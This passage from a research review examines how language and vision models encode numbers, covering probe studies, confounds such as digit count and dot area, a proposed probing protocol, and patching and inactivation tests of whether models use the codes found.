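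This weakens studies that rely on spectra alone, but it doesn't affect Levy and Geva's main result, because their probes correctly decoded digits from numbers left out of training. Readable remainders also seem somewhat useful in practice. When Fu and colleagues later trained two of their Transformers to add, the one first trained on ordinary text learned faster than the one first trained on random numbers.

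### Similarity judgements that mix size and spelling

A model's answers can also show a mixture of codes. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, similarity ratings from six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, mixed numerical distance with edit distance. All the numbers were single tokens, so token count can't explain the pattern.

On average, numerical distance alone explained 61 per cent of the variance in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21 per cent, and the two together explained 73 per cent. The combined figure fell to 57 per cent when the researchers replaced their numerical distance with ordinary difference.

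The study's numerical distance, labelled "Log-Linear", is 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|), which equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. Like distance on a logarithmic line, it depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, but it levels off when they are very different, as distances in a place code do. The result favours compression over even spacing, but it doesn't distinguish a logarithmic line from tuned units.

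The prompt changed how much each distance explained. The researchers wrote the numbers either as int(), which marks a number in many programming languages, or as str(), which marks a string of characters. With str(), edit distance alone explained 31 per cent and numerical distance 41 per cent. With int(), edit distance explained 16 per cent and numerical distance 65 per cent. Edit distance therefore still had some influence even when the prompt explicitly marked the items as numbers.

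Unfamiliar notation had a larger effect. For Llama 3.1 70B, numerical distance explained 78 per cent of the variance for ordinary numbers but 34 per cent for numbers written in base 4. The share explained by edit distance rose from 11 to 37 per cent.

Both kinds of distance were also present inside Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 25, the researchers trained one linear probe to predict the numerical distance between the two numbers in the prompt and another to predict their edit distance. The first probe's output correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The second probe was less selective, and its output correlated at 0.53 with numerical distance and 0.65 with edit distance.

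The mixture can cause errors in ordinary tasks. One test asked models to choose which of two test tubes, at 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a target concentration of 785. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube, the one with digits more like the target's, in 37 per cent of such three-digit cases and 47 per cent of five-digit ones. GPT-4o made this error in less than 0.5 per cent of cases at either length.

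In edit distance, 8 is as far from 3 as it is from 9, but on a digit circle 8 is next to 9. The ratings therefore show that shared digits matter, but not that the models arrange digits in a circle.

### Which disagreements remain

Some of the disagreements disappear if a hidden state can hold more than one code. Cacioli, trying to reconcile the earlier studies, argues that a linear probe can read magnitude accurately even when the spacing is log-compressed. A model can also represent digits on circles and still show logarithmic distances among widely spaced round numbers. Recent studies that allow for combined codes tend to find them. For example, *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes a separate region for each digit in the last layer of Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B, with continuous curves for the running total passing through these regions.

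Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, compared how well a line, a circle, a helix and three other shapes fitted the same hidden states from GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. The models had just processed an addition or multiplication of two numbers below 100. In all 338 comparisons with strong support, the best shape was either a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the number) or a torus, which combines two cycles. The ribbon usually fitted quantities such as the sum best, because it combines a trend in size with a repeating cycle. But they did not test a logarithmic line or tuned units.

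Researchers still disagree about how models space magnitudes. Most of the evidence for logarithmic spacing comes from sets of numbers in which digit count rises with magnitude, and most of that for a linear term comes from ranges too narrow to test it. It is also unclear whether any model has a place code for numerals like the one Claude 3.5 Haiku has for character counts.

Some differences between models seem to be real. Juan and colleagues trained a small set of directions that controlled a model's answer to a sum, then kept only the 11 that best matched periodic features. These recovered 84 per cent of the effect in Llama 3.1 8B but 23 per cent in Gemma 4 12B. Fu and colleagues tested for the remainder after division by 7, which cycles of 2, 5 and 10 do not supply directly. A linear probe could decode it from the embeddings of DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 84, but not from those of Llama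 3 8B.

Training can also lead otherwise identical networks to different codes. When Fu and colleagues trained Transformers on sums in which every number was a single token, the spectrum depended on the random starting weights and the training algorithm. With longer numbers split into several tokens, the networks all developed readable cycles of 2, 5 and 10. There may therefore be no single code that all models use.

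A single experiment could separate the codes in any one model. Researchers would record hidden states at every layer for numbers from 1 to 9,999, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale but with random digits after the first. They would then fit all the candidate codes together: n, log n, digit circles, smooth cycles, tuned units and digit count. Finally, they would leave out each candidate in turn and measure how much worse the fit predicts the hidden states for new numbers.

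A few of the numbers show why this would work. The units digits of 44 and 49 are on opposite sides of the circle, as are those of 444 and 449, so digit circles add the same amount to the squared distance in both pairs. Any remaining difference between the pairs should come from magnitude. An evenly spaced line makes the two gaps equal, while a logarithmic line makes the gap between 44 and 49 almost ten times as wide as the other. To test for digits, the researchers could compare 444 with 449 and 454. Any number line puts 449 closer to 444 than 454 is, but digit circles put 454 closer. To test for tuned units, they could compare 44 with 444 and 4,444. After subtracting the digits' contribution, a logarithmic line puts 4,444 about twice as far from 44 as 444 is, while narrowly tuned units make the two distances about equal.

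## Designing a probe that separates number from what varies with it

A probe can predict number accurately by detecting something else that increases with it, such as how much of an image the dots cover or how many digits a numeral has. Psychologists who study numerosity have always faced this problem. Their best solution so far is partial, but researchers can adapt it for networks.

### Why two displays never differ only in number

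Suppose one card has 8 dots and another has 16. If all the dots are the same size, the second card has twice the total dot area. If the total area is the same, each dot on the second card has half the area. The 16 dots must also either cover a larger region or sit closer together. *Significant Inter-Test Reliability across Approximate Number System Assessments* gives the general rule that a feature of the whole array, such as total area, equals the matching feature of its items multiplied by the number of items. Changing the number therefore changes at least one of the two features.

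Holding one feature constant can make another correlate more strongly with number. *Data describing the accuracy of non-numerical visual features* reports a correlation of −0.89 between item area and the logarithm of number in a common type of display with constant total area. The correlation between the logarithm of item area and the logarithm of number would be exactly −1, because each item's area is the total area divided by the number of items.

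Leibovich, Katzin and colleagues (2017), in *From "sense of number" to "sense of magnitude"*, argue that this problem undermines most of the evidence for an inborn sense of number. Experimenters usually fix one visual feature, or fix different features on different trials, so on each trial some other feature still shows which set has more items. They think people and animals start instead with a general sense of magnitude, which covers area, density and similar quantities.

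Finding Weber's law in a network's errors doesn't show that the network represents number, because behaviour based on cues other than number can reproduce the usual signs of numerical cognition. Gebuis and Reynvoet (2012), in *The Role of Visual Information in Numerosity Estimation*, asked people to estimate numbers of dots in displays where no single visual property predicted number, and found that visual properties still influenced the estimates. Szűcs, Nobes and colleagues (2013), in *Visual stimulus parameters seriously compromise the measurement of approximate number system acuity*, tested seven-year-olds and adults and argue that visual cues can distort both a measured Weber fraction and comparisons between the two age groups. Lorenzi and colleagues describe an experiment in which bees appeared to have learned to discriminate number, until further controls showed that they relied on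 continuous quantities.

Kramer and Bressan (2017), in *From 'sense of number' to 'sense of magnitude'*, side with the critics but point out that Allik and Tuulmets had made the same case 25 years before the 2017 review, with a quantitative model. In that model, each dot occupies a small disc of space, and people judge number by the total area the discs cover. Their estimates are nearly right when the dots are well spread out and too low when the dots cluster.

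Lourenco, Aulet and colleagues (2017) replied in *Right idea, wrong magnitude system* that number and continuous magnitudes are more deeply connected than the critics allow, but that infants already represent number independently. Infants can detect a twofold change in number but need a fourfold change in total area. When dot size stays the same, doubling the number only doubles the total area, so area can't explain why infants notice the change. Anobile, Burr and colleagues (2018), in *Independent adaptation mechanisms for numerosity and size perception*, found that people adapt to number and size separately, which would be surprising if one system handled both.

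Both sides accept that visual features influence judgements of number. Finding that area biases these judgements doesn't settle whether people work out number from area, and neither does an experiment that controls only area. Researchers therefore need to measure how much each feature contributes.

### Number, size and spacing

DeWind, Adams, Platt and Brannon (2015) developed a way to do this. Instead of trying to hold features constant, they vary them in a balanced way. They start from the fact that number equals total area divided by item area, so

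log n = log(total area) − log(item area).

They then define a second quantity, which they call size, by adding the two terms instead of subtracting them:

log(size) = log(total area) + log(item area).

On a graph of log total area against log item area, number increases along one diagonal and size along the other. The diagonals are at right angles, so an experimenter can combine any number with any size. The same is true of spacing, because number also equals the area of the region that contains the dots divided by the area per dot, and log(spacing) is the sum of the logarithms of those two areas.

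The table shows three ways to go from 8 dots to 16. Each entry is the factor by which a feature changes.

| What stays the same | Item area | Total area | Total perimeter | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total area | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Item area | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Size | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.68 | 1.00 |

Even when size is held constant, number is confounded with total area and item area, because any change in number is split equally between them, in opposite directions. If number and size vary independently over equally wide ranges, log number correlates at 0.71 with log total area and at −0.71 with log item area, so neither area is a good substitute for number.

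Total perimeter still varies closely with number. Park, in *Flawed stimulus design in additive-area heuristic studies*, gives its logarithm as three-quarters of log number plus a quarter of log size, plus a constant, so it correlates at 0.95 with number in the same balanced design. Defining size from perimeters instead of areas lowers this correlation to 0.71, but total area then varies over a much wider range.

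To find out what an observer uses, the experimenter shows many pairs of displays and fits the probability of choosing the one on the right:

p = Φ(β₀ + β_num log₂ r_num + β_size log₂ r_size + β_spacing log₂ r_spacing).

Each r is the right-hand display's value divided by the left-hand display's, β₀ allows for a preference for one side, and Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. The full model also allows for occasional random answers. The last three coefficients form a vector whose direction shows which feature best explains the choices. For someone who judges only by number, the vector lies along the number axis. Judging by total area makes β_num and β_size equal, so the vector is 45 degrees from that axis. Judging by total perimeter puts it only 18.4 degrees from the axis.

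The coefficient for number has to be read together with the coefficient for the other feature in the model. Park reanalysed an experiment by Tomlinson and colleagues in which adults judged total area. The coefficient for number was 1.06 when the other feature was size, −0.34 when it was total area, and −3.13 when it was total perimeter. All three models express the same result. In the perimeter model, for example, the coefficient for perimeter was 5.60, and 0.75 × 5.60 − 3.13 is about 1.06. A researcher who read the −3.13 alone would wrongly conclude that more dots made an array look smaller.

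The choice of displays matters as much as the analysis. Yousif and Keil concluded that people judge area by adding the widths and heights of items, a measure equivalent to total perimeter. Park argues that their skewed and unbalanced displays could produce these results even if people perceive area and number without bias. In Yousif and Keil's first experiments, differences in number correlated at −0.81 with differences in true area and at 0.92 with differences in additive area. In a later experiment, number varied by a ratio of about 1.4 to 1, while size varied by 5.6 to 1. When Tomlinson and colleagues used balanced displays, adults' judgements of area followed true area most closely.

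The same analysis works for a probe, with the probe's output in place of the observer's choice. The researcher regresses the output on log number, log size and log spacing. If the output depends only on total area, the coefficients for number and size will be equal. If it depends only on total perimeter, the coefficient for size will be a third of the one for number.

### People and networks on the same dots

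*Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues, 2019) used this method to compare 40 students with 144 networks. The test images had 7 to 28 dots and covered every combination of 13 levels each of number, size and spacing. The students saw 300 pairs for a quarter of a second each and chose the image with more dots.

Testolin and colleagues first trained networks to reproduce 65,912 other dot images, without labels for the number of dots. They then trained a linear classifier, effectively a probe, to compare two images from the activity in a network's deepest layer. They trained the classifier in the same way on networks after one pass through the images ("young") and after 200 passes ("mature"), so any difference between the two had to come from the hidden states.

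| Observer | Angle from number | Angle from total perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10.8° | 18.4° |
| Young networks | 15.6° | 11.7° |
| Mature networks | 4.5° | 16.0° |

The students were right 83 per cent of the time, and number explained their choices better than any other feature, but only five of the 40 showed no measurable bias from size or spacing. The mature networks were closer to the number axis than the students were. The young networks could also compare the images, but total perimeter explained their choices better than number did. Their Weber fraction was about 0.32, compared with 0.22 for the mature networks, so judged by accuracy alone they would have looked like less precise versions of the mature ones.

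Representational similarity analysis gave a less clear result. In the mature version of the best-performing network, distances between hidden states correlated equally well with differences in number and in total perimeter (0.33 for each). This isn't surprising, since number and size each covered a fourfold range in these images, so the logarithms of number and perimeter correlate at about 0.95. The later version of the study, *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* (2020), adds a regression in which number had a much larger coefficient than size or spacing. But number would also have the largest coefficient if the network represented only perimeter. The classifier angles are better evidence because they compare number and perimeter directly.

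### When fixing total area makes counting easier

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Numerosity VLM*, applied similar controls to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their benchmark has 10,800 images of apples, butterflies or human figures, showing 12 different numbers of objects, from 1 to 100, under six conditions. Seven models chose the number of objects in each image from a list of options. Guessing would be right about 8 per cent of the time. The table gives the average accuracy of the four models that did well and of the three that did poorly.

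| Condition | Stronger four | Weaker three |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: items of constant size, placed at random | 77.8% | 20.2% |
| Total area fixed | 79.1% | 32.2% |
| Perimeter of the group's outline fixed | 77.7% | 20.9% |
| Plain coloured shapes instead of pictures | 72.1% | 18.2% |
| Coloured dots | 77.7% | 17.2% |
| Grey dots | 80.9% | 17.8% |

Both groups of models did better when total area no longer varied with number, and the weaker models gained 12 percentage points. One would expect models that relied on total area to do worse.

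The way the researchers fixed total area probably explains this. Each baseline item covered 2,500 square pixels. In the fixed-area condition, the items together covered 250,000 square pixels, so each of n items had 100/n times its baseline area. A single apple filled about a quarter of the image, and items were as small as in the baseline only when there were 100 of them. Larger items are easier to detect, especially for a model that lowers the resolution of its input. CLIP, one of the weaker models, shrinks each image to 224 pixels across, which leaves a baseline item about 11 pixels wide.

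The condition removed one cue but made item size a perfect predictor of number, since every number had its own item size. Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying item size independently of number. If large items are just easier to see, accuracy should rise with item size at every number. If models use item size as a cue, they should give lower answers when the items are large.

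The benchmark's probes have a similar weakness. At each layer, Fu, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the number of dots, using either a single summary token or the average hidden state across the image. They found information about number early in the vision part of both strong and weak models. The two groups differed mainly in the later layers of the language part, so they attribute differences in accuracy more to the language part than to the vision part.

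But they trained the probes on the coloured dots, which had the same sizes and positions as the baseline items, so total dot area was always 2,500 square pixels times n. An average across the image is a good measure of how much of it the dots cover, so the early layers might contain area instead of number. Applying the same probes to dots with a fixed total area of 250,000 square pixels would test this. A probe that reads only area should output 100 every time, because 100 baseline dots have that total area.

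Fu, Li and colleagues also examined how the language part of each model represents numerals, using the sentence "The number is n." for every n from 1 to 100. In the stronger models, a logarithmic curve explained 95 per cent of the variation along the first principal component, compared with 73 per cent for a straight line. Numeral length is a confound here, because digit count alone explains about 58 per cent of the variance in log n over this range but only 27 per cent of the variance in n. A component that partly followed length would therefore favour the logarithmic fit.

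### The same problem in text

Numerals have a counterpart to the rule for dots. Any whole number can be written as m × 10^k, with m at least 1 and less than 10, so

log₁₀ n = k + log₁₀ m.

For 570, k is 2 and m is 5.7. A whole number has k + 1 digits, and m is those digits with a decimal point after the first. Changing a whole number's magnitude therefore changes its length, its digits or both. The table lists the main properties that vary with magnitude in text, with an example of how to separate each from magnitude.

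| Property | Why it varies with magnitude | A contrast that helps separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Digit count | Larger whole numbers are longer | 50 and 60 against 90 and 108: both ratios are 1.2, but only the second pair differs in length |
| Token count | Longer numerals usually need more tokens | 375 is one token in Llama 3 and three in Mistral |
| Word frequency | Small numbers and round numbers are more common | 500 and 497 are close in magnitude, but 500 is much more common |
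| String similarity | Nearby numbers often share their first digits | 199 is next to 200 but has more digits in common with 899 |
| Notation | Writers often use scientific notation for very large numbers | 4,700, 4.7 × 10^3 and "four thousand seven hundred" |
| Sentence frame | Each kind of sentence has its own typical range | 47 as an age, a price and a page number |

Digit count is the hardest confound to separate from magnitude. Between 100 and 999, length is constant while log₁₀ n rises by almost 1, so a probe that still works within this range isn't just reading length. Decimals can keep string length constant over a wider range, since 0.57, 5.70 and 57.0 all have four characters. But the decimal point's position then becomes a cue to magnitude, so a convincing result would need both designs.

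### A protocol for probing number

The following steps are for numerals in a language model. Most also apply to images, with size and spacing as the confounds.

1. **Choose round and non-round numbers across several powers of ten.** A suitable set might run from 1 to 9,999, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with each round number accompanied by less common neighbours, such as 300 with 297 and 304. The neighbours show how much of the result depends on roundness. Cacioli's mostly round numbers could hardly have revealed a cycle in the units digit. The range matters too. Nieder and Miller showed their monkeys at most five dots, so a neuron that responded most to five might have preferred a larger number.

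2. **Cross number with each confound.** At every magnitude, the set should include common and uncommon numerals, several notations and several kinds of sentence. The researcher should check the correlations between these properties before running the model, and fit their effects on the probe's output together. Park's reanalysis shows how far a coefficient can mislead when its neighbours in the model are correlated. Fixing a property is not a substitute for crossing it, as the fixed-area images in *Numerosity VLM* demonstrate. Where full crossing is impossible, as with digit count, the researcher can report results separately for each length.

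3. **Hold out whole numbers, ranges, notations and contexts.** If 47 appears in both the training and test sentences, a probe can succeed by recognising the token. Štefánik and colleagues avoided this by using different numbers for training and testing. Holding out a range is harder and can help identify the code. A probe for n or log n trained on numbers up to 999 can in principle extend to 5,000, and a probe for the units digit can too, but one that relies on tuned units has had no chance to learn what the units for 5,000 signify. Probes can also fail when the notation changes, as Yuchi and colleagues found, or when they move from artificial sums to ordinary text.

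Context can make a probe look much more precise than it is. In Mistral 7B, Yuchi and colleagues' probes had a median error of 2.3 per cent on artificial questions but 19 per cent on scientific papers, where they explained only about half the variance in log-magnitude. The researchers attribute the lower error to overfitting to very specific prompt formats. They also suggest that numbers in papers have many roles, which the model may represent in different subspaces.

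4. **Compare linear, logarithmic, periodic and tuned probes of equal capacity.** A line needs one output, while four cycles need eight, a sine and a cosine for each. If both probes read the same 50 principal components, the periodic one has 400 weights and the linear one has 50. The researcher could run the comparison once with equal inputs and once with equal numbers of weights, by letting the linear probe read 400 components. A code that wins both times doesn't owe its success to either choice.

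All the probes should also be tested the same way. Scoring only exact matches, as Kadlčík and colleagues did, favours codes that identify numbers exactly. Reporting typical relative error as well would credit a probe that recovers the approximate magnitude. Even with both measures, a linear probe can't always distinguish a tuned code from a smooth curve, because the two can describe the same hidden states, as Gurnee and colleagues showed. Each probe should be trained on several orderings of the examples, because Testolin and colleagues found that their mature networks compared numbers slightly more precisely when the classifier was trained on easy pairs first.

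5. **Repeat everything with shuffled labels.** Cacioli's perfect fit at every layer shows what an oversized probe can do with its own training data. All the sentences that contain 47 should receive the same wrong label, because giving each sentence its own label would make the control too easy to beat. A second shuffle should exchange labels only between numbers of the same length, much like the control that Zhu and colleagues used. If a probe trained on these labels still predicts the magnitude of new numbers fairly well, length explains that part of the original result.

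6. **Choose units on one half of the data and test them on the other.** This applies to any search for neurons or learned features with a preferred number. Chen and Verguts showed that noise can make rising and falling neurons look tuned, and number-selective units in image networks raise similar doubts. A unit that seems to prefer 30 in the first half should also respond more to 30 than to 20 or 40 in the second. For a stricter test, the two halves can differ in a confound. The researcher might choose units using digits and test them using number words, or choose them with small dots and test them with large ones.

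7. **Report error as a function of n.** A single score can hide errors that matter, as the high correlations of Zhu and colleagues did. Yuchi and colleagues used their probes' readings to decide which of two numbers was larger. Accuracy declined when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and it was no better than chance when they differed by less than about 15 per cent.

The pattern of errors also helps identify the code. Suppose a probe is typically wrong by 2 when the number is 50. If the noise is constant, the probe should also be wrong by about 2 at 5,000 on an evenly spaced line, but by about 200 on a logarithmic one. A digit-wise code should produce many errors of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. Plotting the full distribution of errors at each magnitude would show these patterns, which an average would hide.

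The ends of the range need care because the answer options can bias errors there. In *Numerosity VLM*, every model's average answer was too low for sets of more than 50 objects, which resembles underestimation in people. But 100 was the largest number in the test, so if it was also the largest option, any mistake about 100 objects had to be too low. If the options were the benchmark's 12 numbers, which average 25, random guesses would also be too high on average for small sets and too low for large ones. Including options well above the largest number shown would reveal how much of the underestimation comes from the models.

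## Whether the network uses the code a probe finds

A well-controlled probe can show that a hidden state contains a number, but not that the network uses the number to produce its answer. Neuroscientists have the same problem with number neurons, whose firing may follow the number of dots an animal sees without affecting its behavior. One way to test for an effect is to switch the neurons off.

### Inactivating parietal cortex

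Macaques have number-tuned neurons in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) and neurons whose firing rises or falls with number in the nearby lateral intraparietal area (LIP). In *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus*, DeWind, Peng and colleagues (2017) injected one area or the other, on one side of the brain, with muscimol, a drug that suppresses firing. Two monkeys chose between two groups of dots by looking at one. The correct group was the one with more red dots in the number task and the one with the redder hue in the colour task. If either area were specialised for number, the drug should have impaired performance more on the number task than on the colour task.

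The monkeys' performance worsened about equally in both tasks, mainly late in the session and on the side of the visual field opposite the injection. Inactivating VIP slowed their responses slightly but did not reduce their accuracy. Inactivating LIP lowered their accuracy on the affected side from 86 to 81 per cent and raised their response time from 52 to 80 milliseconds. In one of the two analyses, the drug reduced accuracy slightly more in the colour task than in the number task.

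Sawamura, Shima and Tanji (2010) found a more specific effect in another parietal region, area 5. Their monkeys had learned to make a certain number of movements in a row. Muscimol disrupted this task but not a control task with the same movements. DeWind and colleagues call this the strongest evidence for dedicated number processing in macaque parietal cortex, but doubt that producing a number of movements and judging a number of dots use the same mechanism.

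Their result has several possible explanations. LIP may direct attention or help with any visual choice. The monkeys may also have ranked the colours by redness, in which case both tasks could depend on a general system for comparing magnitudes. Lorenzi and colleagues trace this idea through earlier work on space, time and number. A third task that muscimol left intact would have helped to rule out some of these explanations.

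Monkeys may normally use a brain area even if inactivating it has only a weak effect, because the rest of the brain can adjust. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022) reports that monkeys compensated for such deficits on two time scales.

Experiments on networks need the same precautions. Removing a number code should harm number tasks more than other tasks of similar difficulty. The removal test on Claude 3.5 Haiku partly met this standard, because removing the character-count curve harmed line-break predictions and little else.

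### Comparisons that a probe gets right and the model gets wrong

Yuchi and colleagues found a large gap between a probe's accuracy and the models' own accuracy on questions that compare numbers in different notations. They trained the probe, a linear classifier, to pick the larger number from the hidden state at the last token of the question. The table shows both accuracies on new questions, before and after two kinds of fine-tuning.

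| Model | Model's answers | Linear classifier | Answers after fine-tuning | Answers after fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
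| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

The comparison between the first two columns gives the classifier an advantage, because it was trained on 8,000 questions while each model saw one worked example in its prompt. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the same 8,000 questions, the average gap shrank from 39 percentage points to 5, so most of the original gap may come from a lack of training on the task.

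Some models hardly compared the numbers. Llama 2 always chose the number in the same position as the correct answer in the worked example, and when the researchers reversed the example, its choices reversed too. All the models improved when given up to five examples, but the small ones still did no better than chance when the numbers were within about 7 per cent of each other.

The classifier may also be comparing the numbers itself. If the hidden state contains both log a and log b, a linear classifier can subtract one from the other, so its success doesn't prove that the model has compared them. In four of the seven models, the classifier did much better on close numbers than a probe trained to predict log(a/b). Yuchi and colleagues take this as a sign that those models compare the numbers internally. In the other three, the two probes performed similarly, so the classifier could be making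 the comparison.

It is also unclear whether the models have a single magnitude code for later layers to use. The 2.3 per cent median error on synthetic text came from a probe trained on both decimal and scientific notation. A probe trained only on decimals explained just 56 per cent of the variance in log-magnitude for scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34 per cent for decimals. The mixed probe shows that one direction can predict magnitude in both notations in these prompts, but not that the network uses that direction to determine magnitude.

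Yuchi and colleagues tested whether better internal representations cause better answers by fine-tuning the models again with an extra penalty for the classifier's errors (the "probe loss" in the table). This raised average accuracy by 3.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Half of that gain came from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. Llama 3.1 answered ten fewer questions correctly out of 1,600.

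The gain shows that training the hidden states to separate the two answers can help. But the penalty also gives the model a second training signal about the same questions, so it could help even if the original model never used the code the probe found. Yuchi and colleagues did not test this possibility by editing hidden states while the models were answering.

A similar gap appears in addition. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B on 800 three-digit sums, and it got about half of them wrong. Probes could predict the first digit of the correct total from the hidden state at the equals sign more than 90 per cent of the time, so they must have been right about that digit in at least about 80 per cent of the sums the model got wrong.

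Sun and colleagues checked whether the probes themselves were adding the numbers. At layer 5 of 26, probes could read each digit of both inputs with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy, but they could read the correct total well only in much deeper layers. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have been able to find the total at layer 5. Sun and colleagues think the hidden state probably contains partial, noisy information about the total, which the model fails to decode fully. But the deeper layers might instead just rearrange the inputs so that a probe can add them more easily.

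### Logarithmic spacing without matching behaviour

Cacioli tested whether models with logarithmically spaced hidden states also compare numbers as Weber's law predicts. The main questions used numbers in mixed formats, for example asking whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. Llama 3 8B answered 78.5 per cent correctly, Mistral 7B 74.8 per cent and Qwen2.5 7B 83.9 per cent.

In Llama and Qwen, accuracy depended on the ratio of the two numbers. Their estimated Weber fractions, 0.20 for Llama (95 per cent interval 0.04 to 0.36) and 0.18 for Qwen (0.04 to 1.53), are within the human range but very uncertain. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference, even though its hidden states had much the same spacing.

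Llama's accuracy would also have changed more with the ratio between the numbers if noise on a logarithmic scale were the main cause of its errors. With such noise, an observer who is 75 per cent correct at a 20 per cent difference should score about 57 per cent at a 5 per cent difference and almost 100 per cent at a threefold one. Llama scored 75 per cent at the 5 per cent difference and 89 per cent at the threefold one. Many of its mistakes probably have another source, such as trouble converting "three dozen" to 36.

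With plain numerals, Llama and Qwen were almost perfect, while Mistral always favoured the same answer position and scored 50 per cent. Cacioli concludes that Mistral has the magnitude code but can't use it for comparison. However, Mistral scored above 97 per cent on the numeral comparisons in the first patching experiment, so it can compare numerals with at least some prompts.

Llama and Mistral were also at chance on durations and distances, although their representations of both were logarithmically spaced. These questions mixed units, for example comparing a year with 200 days, so the models may have failed to convert the units. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit but did not.

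### Patching early and late layers

Cacioli repeated the experiment with mixed-format questions because the high accuracy on numerals left little room for patching to change the answers. For 200 of these questions, Cacioli shifted hidden states along a probe's direction for log-magnitude and measured how much the probability of the answer changed, using ten random directions as controls. The second layer listed for each model is the one where the logarithmic spacing was clearest.

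| Model and layer | Average change in probability | Compared with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.07 times |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 23 | 0.001 or 0.011 | 1.22 times |
| Mistral 7B, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.85 times |
| Mistral 7B, layer 22 | 0.001 | 2.29 times |

Cacioli's table gives the change at layer 23 of Llama as 0.001, but the discussion gives it as 0.011, compared with 0.009 for random directions. The 0.011 figure is probably right, because dividing it by 0.009 gives the reported ratio of 1.22. If so, the change is as large as the one at Mistral's layer 13, but in Llama random directions had almost the same effect.

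Cacioli concludes that the layers with the clearest geometry are not the ones that do the comparison. The evidence comes mostly from Llama, because Mistral's two ratios are similar. Even the largest effect is only 2.8 percentage points. The choice of direction is also uncertain, because many other directions would have fitted Cacioli's 26 numbers equally well. In the edits to birth years in Llama 2, the best-fitting direction had no effect.

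Timing could also explain the result. Attention heads have to copy information about each number to the end of the question before the model can answer. If Cacioli shifted the hidden states of the numbers themselves, a shift at layer 23 of 32 may have come after this copying. El-Shangiti and colleagues likewise found that their shifts to people's names worked only in the earlier layers. A late shift can therefore fail even if the network used the same code earlier.

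### Counting objects in images

Vision-language models show an even wider gap. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count black stones on Go boards and characters in text. The training text had up to 99 characters, but the training images had at most 49 black stones. The model made no mistakes on images with up to 49 black stones. It was wrong on every image with 50 or more, although it counted up to 99 characters perfectly.

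The researchers' probe classifies each of the 361 points on the board separately as having a black stone or not, and they add up the results to get the number of stones. This total was exact for up to 120 stones. Each stone was the size of one image patch, which makes the classification easy. The result shows that the vision part of the model detects every stone, but not that the model has counted them.

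In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection to an earlier study that used simple synthetic images. They point out that a linear probe can exceed 99 per cent accuracy on such images before the model has processed them.

Pang and colleagues have better evidence from a second task, in which the model judged whether an image and a list of characters contained the same number of items. With 50 to 99 stones, the model could never name the number, but it judged the match correctly more than 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. It must therefore have some information about these quantities that it can use for matching. Above 99, its accuracy fell to chance.

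They attribute the failure to the last step, where the model turns a quantity into a number word. Its wrong answers clustered at 49, the largest number it had seen with an image, and at small numbers such as 5 and 6. Sometimes it gave no answer. This fits their explanation, but one might also expect it from a model that has never had to give a number above 49 for an image.

Their other evidence is weaker. Hiding up to three stones from the model's attention almost always lowered its answer by exactly the number hidden, but they tested this only on boards with up to 49 stones, where the model already counted correctly. They also report that counting in images and counting in text relied on entirely different attention heads in 74 per cent of cases. But the language part of this model has only four heads, so if each task relied on one head chosen at random, the two would differ 75 per cent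 of the time.

Pang and colleagues tested whether a large model fails in the same way by giving Qwen3-VL-32B smaller boards with up to 20 black stones. The stone-detecting probe was off by less than 0.1 stones on average, but the model's answers were close to guessing on boards with more than eight stones. Here too, the probe shows that the model detects the stones, and the failure could lie anywhere between detecting them and naming their number.

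Activation patching can narrow down which hidden states affect the answer. Che and colleagues made 100 pairs of images that had different numbers of dots, such as three and five, but otherwise the same layout. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they patched hidden states from one image into the run on the other and checked whether the answer changed to match the first image. Before layer 15 of 28, patching the image's hidden states strongly affected the answer. From layer 15 on, patching them had less effect, while patching the last token of the prompt had more, with its effect peaking at layer 23.

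Information about number therefore moves from the image to the end of the prompt mainly in layers 15 to 22. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B showed the same pattern. In the older LLaVA-1.5, the image also lost its influence, but the last prompt token did not become influential in its place, which may be why this model counts poorly.

Their probe for number also gives different results from the stone detector. It predicts the count from the average of the hidden states of the patches that contain objects. An average doesn't grow with the number of patches, so the probe can't succeed just by adding them up. Its accuracy started low and rose sharply between layers 15 and 23, which suggests that the model computes the count while moving the information, not in the vision part.

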